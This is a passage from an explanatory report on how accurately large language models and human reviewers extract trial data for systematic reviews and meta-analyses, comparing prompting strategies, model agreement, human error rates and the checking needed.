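The result for outside knowledge is more likely to hold, because the problem doesn't depend on the model's skill. If a program adds three abstracts about similar drugs to the cardolexin report, the prompt contains death counts from three other trials. A good model will ignore them, but it can't learn from them how many people died in the cardolexin trial. Outside text could still help a model understand an unfamiliar abbreviation or recognise two names for the same drug.

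Similar labelled examples are more useful than outside knowledge. Ge, Das and colleagues (2025) tested both with GPT-4 in *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition*. The outside knowledge came from UMLS, a large catalogue of medical terms. A program chose the examples by finding labelled texts that share many words with the new one, giving rare words more weight. The table shows F1 in percent.

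| Dataset | Basic prompt | Basic prompt with UMLS | Full prompt, five random examples | Full prompt, five similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI (diseases) | 33.6 | 30.9 | 46.9 | 60.1 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 69.4 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 85.9 |
| MIMIC III (clinical notes) | 56.6 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 76.2 |
| Reddit-Impacts (social media) | 20.2 | 20.5 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| MedMentions (many entity types) | 13.8 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 38.0 |

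Using UMLS changed the scores by less than 3 points in either direction. Choosing similar examples instead of random ones added 8 to 13 points on three datasets and about 1 point or less on the other two. A similar example probably helps because it shows how annotators treated the same kind of phrase, which is also much of what fine-tuning teaches.

Adding similar labelled examples to the prompt does not completely replace training. With 20 such examples, GPT-4 reached 64.4% on the NCBI dataset, while fine-tuned BERT models in other studies scored about 90%. The method avoids training, but someone still has to annotate the texts from which the examples are chosen. For results from a three-arm trial, a useful example might be another three-arm trial with a correctly completed record, but no one seems to have tested this.

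### Prompts for specific outcomes, self-review and merged answers

Li and colleagues compared four strategies in their test on 58 trial reports. The baseline was a detailed but generic prompt that asked for study characteristics and outcomes. In the self-review strategy, the model received its first answer and the article again and had to correct any mistakes. In the merging strategy, Gemini combined the baseline answers of all three models. For the task-specific strategy, the researchers wrote a prompt for each review that named the outcomes the review needed, such as bone density at the hip and lower spine.

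The table shows precision and recall for statistical results, which include group sizes, means, standard deviations and adverse events.

| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 0.856 / 0.214 | 0.911 / 0.445 | 0.939 / 0.389 |
| Self-review | 0.854 / 0.231 | 0.905 / 0.441 | 0.928 / 0.464 |
| Task-specific prompt | 0.814 / 0.381 | 0.952 / 0.760 | 0.921 / 0.697 |

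Merging the three baseline answers gave a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 0.430.

The paper reports that task-specific prompts raised recall by 15 percentage points, averaged over three kinds of data. The gain was much larger for statistical results, which matter most for a meta-analysis. The next table shows the average change in recall relative to the generic prompt, in percentage points.

| Strategy | Statistical results | Risk of bias | Study information |
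|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | +2.9 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Merging | +8.1 | +2.8 | +7.0 |
| Task-specific prompt | +26.3 | +1.6 | +16.8 |

Risk of bias covers questions such as whether a trial was blinded. Articles usually describe these features in standard terms, so the generic prompt already found most of them. Naming the outcomes helped much more with statistical results, as it did in Gulikers's thesis.

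Precision changed little, falling by 0.8 points on average with the task-specific prompts and rising by 2.0 with merging. Only the improvement from task-specific prompts over the generic one was statistically significant. Gemini graded all the answers, including its own, but human reviewers agreed with its grades for 96% of 900 sampled fields.

Results also varied between reviews in the same medical field. The best recall for statistical results was 0.79 and 0.61 in the two hypertension reviews, 0.89 and 0.67 in the two on diabetes, and 0.80 and 0.79 in the two on orthopaedics. Task-specific prompts produced all six of these scores, but the best model was Gemini in four reviews, Grok in one and GPT-4o-mini in one. The model that does best on one review may therefore not be the best on the next.

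Merging the three models' answers mostly improved on the weakest model. Merged recall on statistical results was 0.430, twice that of GPT-4o-mini but slightly below that of Gemini alone. The merging rules may explain this. If two models gave the same value, the merging program kept it. If all three differed, it chose the value with the highest stated confidence, or the most complete one if there were no confidence scores. A value that only one model found could be discarded if the program treated two blanks as agreement. Li and colleagues merged only the answers to the generic prompt, so merging might help more with task-specific prompts.

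Self-review did little overall, but it can help a model that leaves out a lot. Oami and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on outcome data more than doubled after a similar prompt. Another easy option is to divide a large request into small, independent ones, which *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* recommends specifically for numbers. In Li and colleagues' study, even the best combination of model and prompt missed about a quarter of the statistical values.

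### Rebuilding and checking a 2×2 table

Prompts can also include instructions for handling papers that don't print the counts. Kravchuk and colleagues tested two prompts, and the looser one lists rules for rebuilding the table from other numbers.

Suppose a paper reports on 40 people with a disease and 160 without it, and gives a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92.5%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The rules give

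$$\text{true positives} = 0.85 \times 40 = 34, \qquad \text{false negatives} = 40 - 34 = 6$$

$$\text{true negatives} = 0.925 \times 160 = 148, \qquad \text{false positives} = 160 - 148 = 12$$

The prompt then requires a check that the true positives and false negatives add up to 40, and the true negatives and false positives to 160. The table shows the result of this check for three mistakes.

| Version | True positives | False negatives | True negatives | False positives | Sums |
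|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 6 | 148 | 12 | 40 and 160 |
| Total of 200 used as both denominators | 170 | 30 | 185 | 15 | 200 and 200 |
| Sensitivity and specificity swapped | 37 | 3 | 136 | 24 | 40 and 160 |
| Figures from another test (60% and 95%) | 24 | 16 | 152 | 8 | 40 and 160 |

The sum check catches the wrong denominator, because 170 true positives and 30 false negatives make 200 people with the disease instead of 40. It misses the swap, because both rows still have the right totals. The odds ratio wouldn't reveal the swap either, because it is 69.9 with or without it.

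A reported positive predictive value would reveal the swap, because it is 73.9% (34/46) for the correct table and 60.7% (37/61) for the swapped one. But if the model takes every figure from the row for another test on the same patients, the numbers will be consistent with each other. No calculation can detect that mistake, so someone has to check the name of the test.

When the paper gives the size of both groups but the table remains unresolved, the prompt has the model try every possible table and choose the one that best fits the reported percentages. With 40 people who have the disease and 160 who don't, there are 41 × 161 = 6,601 possible tables. If the paper gives only a positive predictive value of 73.9% and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) of 96.1%, only the correct table matches both to one decimal place. A short program can find it in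 well under a second.

Rounding limits this method. If the paper rounded the specificity to 93%, the formula would give 149 true negatives among the 160 healthy people, although 148 also rounds to 93%. The prompt's tolerance rule is looser still, allowing a difference of 3 percentage points or one person, whichever is larger. Any count from 144 to 152 falls within 3 points of 92.5%. The other rules should narrow this range, but a table within the tolerance may still be wrong.

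Ordinary software should do these calculations and checks. Although the looser prompt required the sums to match exactly, Gemini 3 Pro produced three inconsistent tables and Claude Opus 4.5 produced two. A program could take only the group sizes and percentages from the model, do the arithmetic, and reject any table whose sums don't match.

The accuracy of the rebuilding rules is still unknown. In the tables with a known answer, the models copied printed counts and never needed the rules, and the tables they tried to rebuild had no reference answer. Kravchuk and colleagues also tested all the rules together, so their results don't show which ones help.

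### Source quotations, blank fields and range checks

Requiring a model to quote the source report for each value makes invented values easier to detect. If a model returns 20 deaths among 120 patients, a program can check that its quotation appears in the source report and contains both numbers. A calculated value needs a quotation for each number used to calculate it.

The quotation rule doesn't stop a model from quoting the wrong passage. A model asked for the day 90 deaths in the cardolexin trial could quote the day 30 deaths accurately and still be wrong. In the study by Çinar-Koraş and colleagues, physicians reviewing 7,326 fields found no values without support in a cited passage, but they rejected 253 answers, most of which were values that needed correction.

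Models also need an option to leave a field blank. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, one study found that repeated runs gave the same answer 94.1% of the time overall but only 77.2% when the paper didn't explicitly report the information. The option to abstain matters most in those cases, but it can also lead to omissions. In Essen, about 30% of the date fields that the system left empty had a value in the record.

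Similar errors get past automatic checks in full review systems. *meta-pipe* (2026), a program that carries out entire systematic reviews, checks whether extracted values fall within a plausible range and are consistent with each other. It can still take numbers from the wrong table, choose the wrong main outcome or confuse two analysis populations, such as intention-to-treat (everyone, in the group to which they were randomised) and per-protocol (only those who followed the treatment plan). Both populations give plausible counts that add up, so both pass range and sum checks.

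*meta-pipe* also prompts the model for a confidence score for each value. Nobody has calibrated these scores, so values scored at 90% may not be right 90% of the time. The developers use the scores only to decide which values to check first.

### Agreement between two models

Comparing two models' answers can reveal errors better than one model's own confidence can. If the models extract the same field independently and give different answers, at least one is wrong, and a person can check that field.

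*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* tests this idea with the spring 2024 versions of GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The models extracted 23 items from each of 17 publications about prostate cancer trials, or 391 items in total. When their answers differed, each model received the other's answer and could revise its own.

| | Items | Accuracy |
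|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo alone | 391 | 89% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 391 | 90% |
| Models agreed at first | 342 | 94% |
| Models disagreed at first | 49 | 41% (GPT-4-turbo), 50% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Agreed after seeing each other's answers | 25 | 76% |
| Still disagreed | 24 | 18% (GPT-4-turbo), 45% (Claude 3 Opus) |

When the models disagreed, each was wrong at least half the time, so disagreement was a strong warning sign. But an accuracy of 94% on 342 items still leaves about 21 errors that disagreement did not reveal. These seem to have been mostly omissions. The agreed answers had 100% precision and 92% recall, so the models rarely agreed on a false value but sometimes missed the same true one.

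If a reviewer corrects all 49 disagreements and accepts everything else, about 21 errors remain among the 391 items (5%), roughly half the error rate of either model alone. If the models first discuss their disagreements, the reviewer has only 24 items to check, but about six more errors get through. That trade-off makes little sense for death counts, though it might be acceptable for descriptive details.

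Newer models also share many of their errors. In the knee surgery study by Vivekanantha and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both fell short of a fully correct answer in 45 of the 384 fields, compared with about 8 expected if their errors had been independent. Not counting any identical wrong answers, the models gave the same answer in 342 fields, but at most 315 of those answers were fully correct. Agreed answers were therefore at most 92% accurate, close to the result for the older models.

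The strict grading explains part of this overlap, because both models often left out the same range or percentage. Two models may also make the same mistake because an article is ambiguous or a table is badly laid out. If a prompt asks for deaths without naming a time point, both may return the count for day 30, and their agreement will make the wrong number look more reliable.

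## How do human extractors compare, and how much checking is needed?

People also make many mistakes when they extract data. In two randomised trials, pairs of people working independently still got about 15% of items wrong after resolving their disagreements. On one test with diagnostic tables, models from late 2025 did better than individual clinicians. The models' output still needs checking, because a system that gets 97% of tables right has about a one in four chance of making at least one error in a ten-trial meta-analysis.

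### How often people get data wrong

Review teams usually extract data in one of two ways. In double extraction, two people fill in the form independently and then resolve any disagreements. In single extraction with verification, one person fills in the form and a second checks it against the article.

Double extraction is slightly more accurate than single extraction with verification, but much slower. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, cite a 2006 trial in which the error rate was 14.5% with double extraction and 17.7% with verification. Double extraction took 49 minutes longer in that trial, according to Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, and pooled results barely differed between the two methods. *A randomized trial provided new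 evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) compared the methods using 26 pairs of extractors. The error rate was 15% with double extraction and 16% with verification, and double extraction took about 66 minutes longer per article.

Experience seems to matter little. In one study that Mathes and colleagues reviewed, the median error rate was between 24% and 28% at every level of experience. In another, half of the reviews examined contained errors, including some from confusing standard deviations with standard errors.

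Like models, people also choose the wrong result. In *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, Mathes and colleagues compared three reviews of hip replacement that covered the same eight trials, using one review as the reference. The other two had selection errors in 8% to 42% of the data, depending on the outcome, and inaccurate numbers in 8% to 17%. The pooled relative risks were still similar. For one outcome, they were 0.85 in the reference review and 0.80 and 0.87 in the others.

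The highest error rates come from the trial that Zhu and colleagues first described in a preprint. About 100 postgraduate students filled in 2×2 tables for ten trials of the antibiotic amoxicillin and ten trials of surgery for broken bones. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that students working alone made an error in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the surgical ones. After they compared answers in pairs, the rates fell to 45% and 40%.

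If the members of a pair had made their errors independently, both would have been wrong on about 42% of the drug trials (0.65 × 0.65) and 36% of the surgical ones. The final error rates were only slightly higher, which is consistent with pairs correcting most of the tables that one member had right but few of those that both had wrong. The students spent only about eight minutes on each trial, in a classroom and in a foreign language, so experienced reviewers should do better.

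Published reviews contain fewer errors, but still many. *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* checked 829 published meta-analyses of side effects against the original trials. The researchers could not reproduce the extracted data for 1,762 of 10,386 trials (17.0%).

### Agreement between people and between runs

Kravchuk and colleagues also had four clinicians extract the 16 diagnostic datasets they gave the models. Each clinician extracted every dataset once, without discussion to settle differences. The clinicians agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, while repeated runs of the same automated system agreed 93.6% to 96.0%of the time.

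This comparison favours the automated systems, because different people have more reasons to disagree than repeated runs of one program have to differ. Comparing runs of different models would be fairer. Based on the published run counts, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro would agree with each other 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the pair, which is still well above the clinicians' 79.2%.

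Runs that give different answers can't all be right, but a model can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong every time. For example, it could always take the day 30 deaths from the cardolexin trial when the review needed day 90. Kravchuk and colleagues used an agreement measure with only three categories (a correct table, a correct abstention and an incorrect answer), so even two different wrong tables count as agreement.

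Simmons and colleagues measured repeatability and accuracy separately. They set the randomness of Llama 3 70B close to zero and repeated each extraction ten times. On average, about seven of the ten answers were identical, and some of the differences between runs were only in wording. In the accuracy test, however, just 42% of the answers were fully accurate.

The clinicians' accuracy can be estimated from the published agreement figures. Kravchuk and colleagues report a second statistic, Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *π* is the share of right answers, the formula for two categories (right and wrong) is

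$$\text{AC1} = \frac{A - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For the clinicians, *A* was 0.792 and AC1 was 0.608, which gives a *π* of either 0.625 or 0.375. The higher value is more plausible and means they got about 40 of their 64 extractions right. By the same measure, the three general models were right in 94% to 98% of 320 attempts each. This is an indirect estimate from four people and eight papers. The study also describes three categories, although its figures fit the two-category formula. Still, the estimate suggests that one person working alone is a weak standard for this task.

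### Trials of people working with a model

The largest trial tested a model as a replacement for one of the two people. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran it within six ongoing systematic reviews. People in one group extracted the data in the usual way, while in the other group Claude extracted the data first and a person verified it. Adjudicators who did not know which method was used then judged 9,341 items from 63 studies.

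| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of true items found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted items that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. But even the assisted method left about 13 errors per study, nearly four of them major, out of about 148 items.

The two methods were probably about equally accurate. The confidence interval for the assisted method, 90.4% to 91.6%, is about as narrow as it would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but items from the same study tend to be right or wrong together, so the real uncertainty is larger. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a model can improve accuracy. The journal version concludes only that assisted extraction may be a viable and more efficient alternative,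 a conclusion the data support better. The trial used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models would presumably leave fewer errors for the person to find.

A smaller trial is much less informative about numbers. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) asked five reviewers in Japan to each summarise four articles about mpox, a viral disease. For some articles, the reviewers received a summary by OpenAI's o3 model. They were 7.9 minutes faster on average with the summaries, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. Ishikane and colleagues report 100% accuracy with and without the model, based on one author's judgement.

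Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, object that none of the model's seven fields was for quantitative data, such as an effect estimate or a denominator. The fields covered details such as a study's theme, time and place, all of which a reader could find in the abstract. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each article. Two of the four articles in the published data were narrative reviews with no results section, and this limit cut off some or all of the results in the other two.

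They also found errors that the author had scored as accurate. One reviewer wrote that 309 patients had been vaccinated, when 309 was the number of people with mpox in a case-control study. The same reviewer gave a start date of April instead of August, although the correct date is in the article's title. Another reviewer summarised the same article twice, first without the model in 58 minutes and then with it in 36. The 22-minute difference is nearly three times the average effect, and some of it probably arose because the reviewer had already read the article.

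The model's summaries were in Japanese, the reviewers' native language, while the comparison group worked from English articles. The trial therefore gives almost no evidence about extracting numbers, and the time saved may be partly due to translation. As of early December 2026, Ishikane and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

The time saved depends on the task and how it is measured. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 research coordinators extracted information from trial protocols, which describe planned trials and contain no results. Their median time fell by 60 minutes (40%) when they used a spreadsheet that a model had already filled in, and their mean time fell by 47 minutes (about 28%).

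Checking time also depends on the quality of the first extraction. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* tested an older machine-learning tool on 75 trials. Reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial's data by hand and 13.8 minutes to correct the tool's extraction. A second reviewer took 8.0 minutes to verify an extraction done by a person.

Better evidence may come from two planned studies. Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) have published a protocol for a randomised trial that compares a person working with AI against human double extraction. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

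### The accuracy a ten-trial meta-analysis needs

A meta-analysis of ten trials with a binary outcome needs ten 2×2 tables, or 40 numbers. In the test by Kravchuk and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 got 97.6% of single cells right. If each of the 40 cells were right with that probability, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be

$$0.976^{40} \approx 0.38$$

But Claude also got 97.3% of whole tables right. Treating the tables as independent gives a much better chance:

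$$0.973^{10} \approx 0.76$$

The difference arises because the errors cluster. Claude got 21 of 880 cells wrong, all in six tables. One mistake, such as reading the wrong row, can make all four cells in a table wrong. If the 21 errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 20 tables.

Each run covered 11 tables that could be derived from the papers. Claude got all 11 right in 14 of its 20 runs (70%), which is close to the 74% predicted by the table-based calculation and well above the 34% predicted by the cell-based one. ChatGPT-5.2 got all 11 right in 11 runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 7.

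The next table applies the calculation to other error rates. The figures for DeepSeek come from the harder tests by Xie and colleagues.

| Who extracted the data | Tables or results fully right | Chance that ten are all right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.3% | 76% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Codex CLI | 84.6% | 19% |
| Authors of published reviews of side effects | 83.0% | 16% |
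| Pairs of students, drug trials | 55.1% | 0.3% |

The rows come from different papers and tasks, so they can't be used to rank people against models. They do show how demanding the standard is, since a system would have to get 99.5% of tables right to have a 95% chance of getting all ten right.

Errors can also cluster in certain meta-analyses. The published reviews of side effects averaged 12.5 trials per meta-analysis. If each trial had independently had a 17% chance of an error, only about 10% of meta-analyses of that size would have been error-free, but a third of the actual meta-analyses were. Some topics or review teams probably produce far more errors than others, though the varying number of trials explains part of the gap.

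Reviewers can check less when errors cluster. The three general models got 37 derivable tables wrong or left them incomplete, and the number of true negatives was wrong or missing in every one. A reviewer who checked only that number would have found all 37 failures with a quarter of the work. The best cell to check depends on the task. When Yun and colleagues tested GPT-4 on treatment trials, it made more errors in event counts than in group sizes, so checking only the group sizes would have missed some wrong tables.

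### Why the size of an error matters

An error rate does not distinguish a count that is off by one from a pair of swapped arms. Suppose ten trials all had the same results as the cardolexin trial, so the pooled odds ratio was 0.50. Either error in one trial would leave nine of the ten tables correct. If a model copied one death count as 21 instead of 20, the pooled odds ratio would still round to 0.50. If it swapped the arms of one trial, that trial's odds ratio would change from 0.5 to 2, and the pooled odds ratio would rise to 0.57.

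Models with similar accuracy can differ in the size of their worst errors. In the test by Kravchuk and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's worst error changed a diagnostic measure by 10.6 percentage points, while the worst errors of ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each changed one by 25 points.

Most human errors seem to have little effect on pooled results. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* repeated the first meta-analysis in each of ten reviews. Half of the results were not fully replicable, but none was meaningfully different from the original. By the same definitions, fewer than 10% of the meta-analyses of side effects would have been meaningfully different.

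Older studies are less reassuring about continuous outcomes. In one that Mathes and colleagues describe, researchers checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and found a substantial error in at least one of the two trials for 63% of the meta-analyses. When they recalculated ten of the affected meta-analyses, the pooled result changed substantially in seven.

Checking every number equally is therefore inefficient. The numbers most worth checking are those from trials with a large weight, those in analyses with few events and those that reverse the direction of a trial's effect.

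### Do checkers miss plausible errors?

Checkers miss errors, but these studies don't directly measure how often they miss plausible but wrong numbers from a model. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors in a model's output and count how many the checkers found. The available trials count only the errors that remain after checking, and that number depends on the quality of the first version as well as on the checker.

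Those remaining errors are mostly omissions. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, 99.2% of the values in the assisted group were right after the human check, but the group still missed 10.6% of the items it should have found. We would expect this if people mainly check the cells that a model has filled in. Comparing a value with its source can show that the value is wrong, but it won't reveal data the model missed, such as a second time point reported three pages later.

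The 309 "vaccinated" patients are an example of a plausible wrong number. The number came from the right article, and an infectious disease specialist who assessed the summary accepted it. Finding the mistake required checking which group the number described. Challener and O'Horo do not state whether the reviewer had used the model for that article, so the case shows a weakness of human checking in general.

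Giving checkers a link to the source may not reduce errors. The 2019 trial also tested software that linked each entry to its location in the article. The error rate was 17%, compared with 16% for ordinary verification, and the work took 20 minutes longer. The researchers still valued the links as an audit trail. Newer tools such as *EviStreams* (2026) display the exact quotation beside every value. This should save time searching, but an accurate quotation can still come from the wrong arm or time point.

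It is safer to have a person extract important numbers before seeing the model's answer. A plausible value from the model then can't influence the person, and any disagreement shows which numbers to recheck. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) gives some support for this. Elicit was right for 81.4% of 602 data points and the human reviewers for 86.7%. Whenever the two gave the same information, it was correct.

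That perfect result may be partly circular, because the reference was itself a consensus. If the researchers built it by settling differences between Elicit and the human reviewers, matching answers would automatically count as correct. The method also takes more time than verification. The two accuracy figures imply that Elicit, the reviewers or both were wrong on between 19% and 32% of the data points, and somebody would have to resolve each of those.

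The benefit of checking depends on how many errors the checker catches. The table shows the chance that all ten tables in a meta-analysis are right, assuming that errors in different tables are independent and that the checker introduces no new ones.

| Share of wrong tables that the checker corrects | Starting from 97.3% right | Starting from 84.6% right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 19% |
| One third | 83% | 34% |
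| 80% | 95% | 73% |
| 95% | 99% | 93% |

Comparing answers in pairs removed about a third of the students' errors. A check that removed the same share of errors would be far from enough for the weaker system and would still leave the better one with a 17% chance of an error.

Everyday use gives a rough idea of how often people change a model's output. *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* used Microsoft's Copilot with GPT-5 for the first extraction, and two people then checked the results in turn. They made minor changes for 43 of 76 publications (57%), mainly to standardise descriptions and calculate values that the articles did not state. The checking was useful, but this count does not include errors that both people missed.

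### Official guidance and the quality of the evidence

Standards for human extraction already prioritize outcome data. Cochrane's rules, as quoted by Mathes and colleagues, described double extraction as particularly important for outcome data but did not require it for study characteristics. The US Institute of Medicine asked for at least two researchers to independently extract quantitative and other critical data.

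In 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support systematic reviews (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) published a joint position statement on AI. It allows reviewers to use AI with human oversight but holds them responsible for the finished review. They should be able to show that a tool will not weaken their methods, and should report how they used it. The statement supports RAISE, a set of recommendations for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis that also covers developers and publishers.

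*GUEST* (2026), a proposal by researchers rather than an official standard, gives more specific advice. It keeps the principle of two independent extractors but accepts that a model might replace one of them. It recommends asking the model for a quotation or page reference for every value, because extraction errors are hard to detect later. It also says that different kinds of error need not be weighted differently. That is hard to accept for meta-analysis, where swapping two trial arms can do much more harm than leaving a field blank.

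Published studies often omit important details that readers would need to justify using a tool. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, surveyed 229 studies published up to December 2025, covering 440 tests of models on tasks such as selecting studies and extracting data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for completeness of reporting was 0.52 overall, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the study protocol.

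The most serious gap is that in 99.8% of the tests, the researchers did not report setting the test set aside before they began improving their prompts. If researchers tune a prompt on some papers and then measure its accuracy on the same papers, the score will probably overstate its accuracy on new ones. Simmons and colleagues, for example, developed their prompts on four articles and included three of them among the 24 they used to measure accuracy.

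Despite these gaps, in 47.5% of the tests the researchers claimed that the model was ready for practical use, though nearly always with qualifications. Lai and colleagues conclude that reporting standards and safeguards need to improve before anyone can recommend routine use. A review team can avoid much of the problem by testing its chosen model on some of its own articles, with a prompt fixed in advance and reference answers that two people extracted independently.
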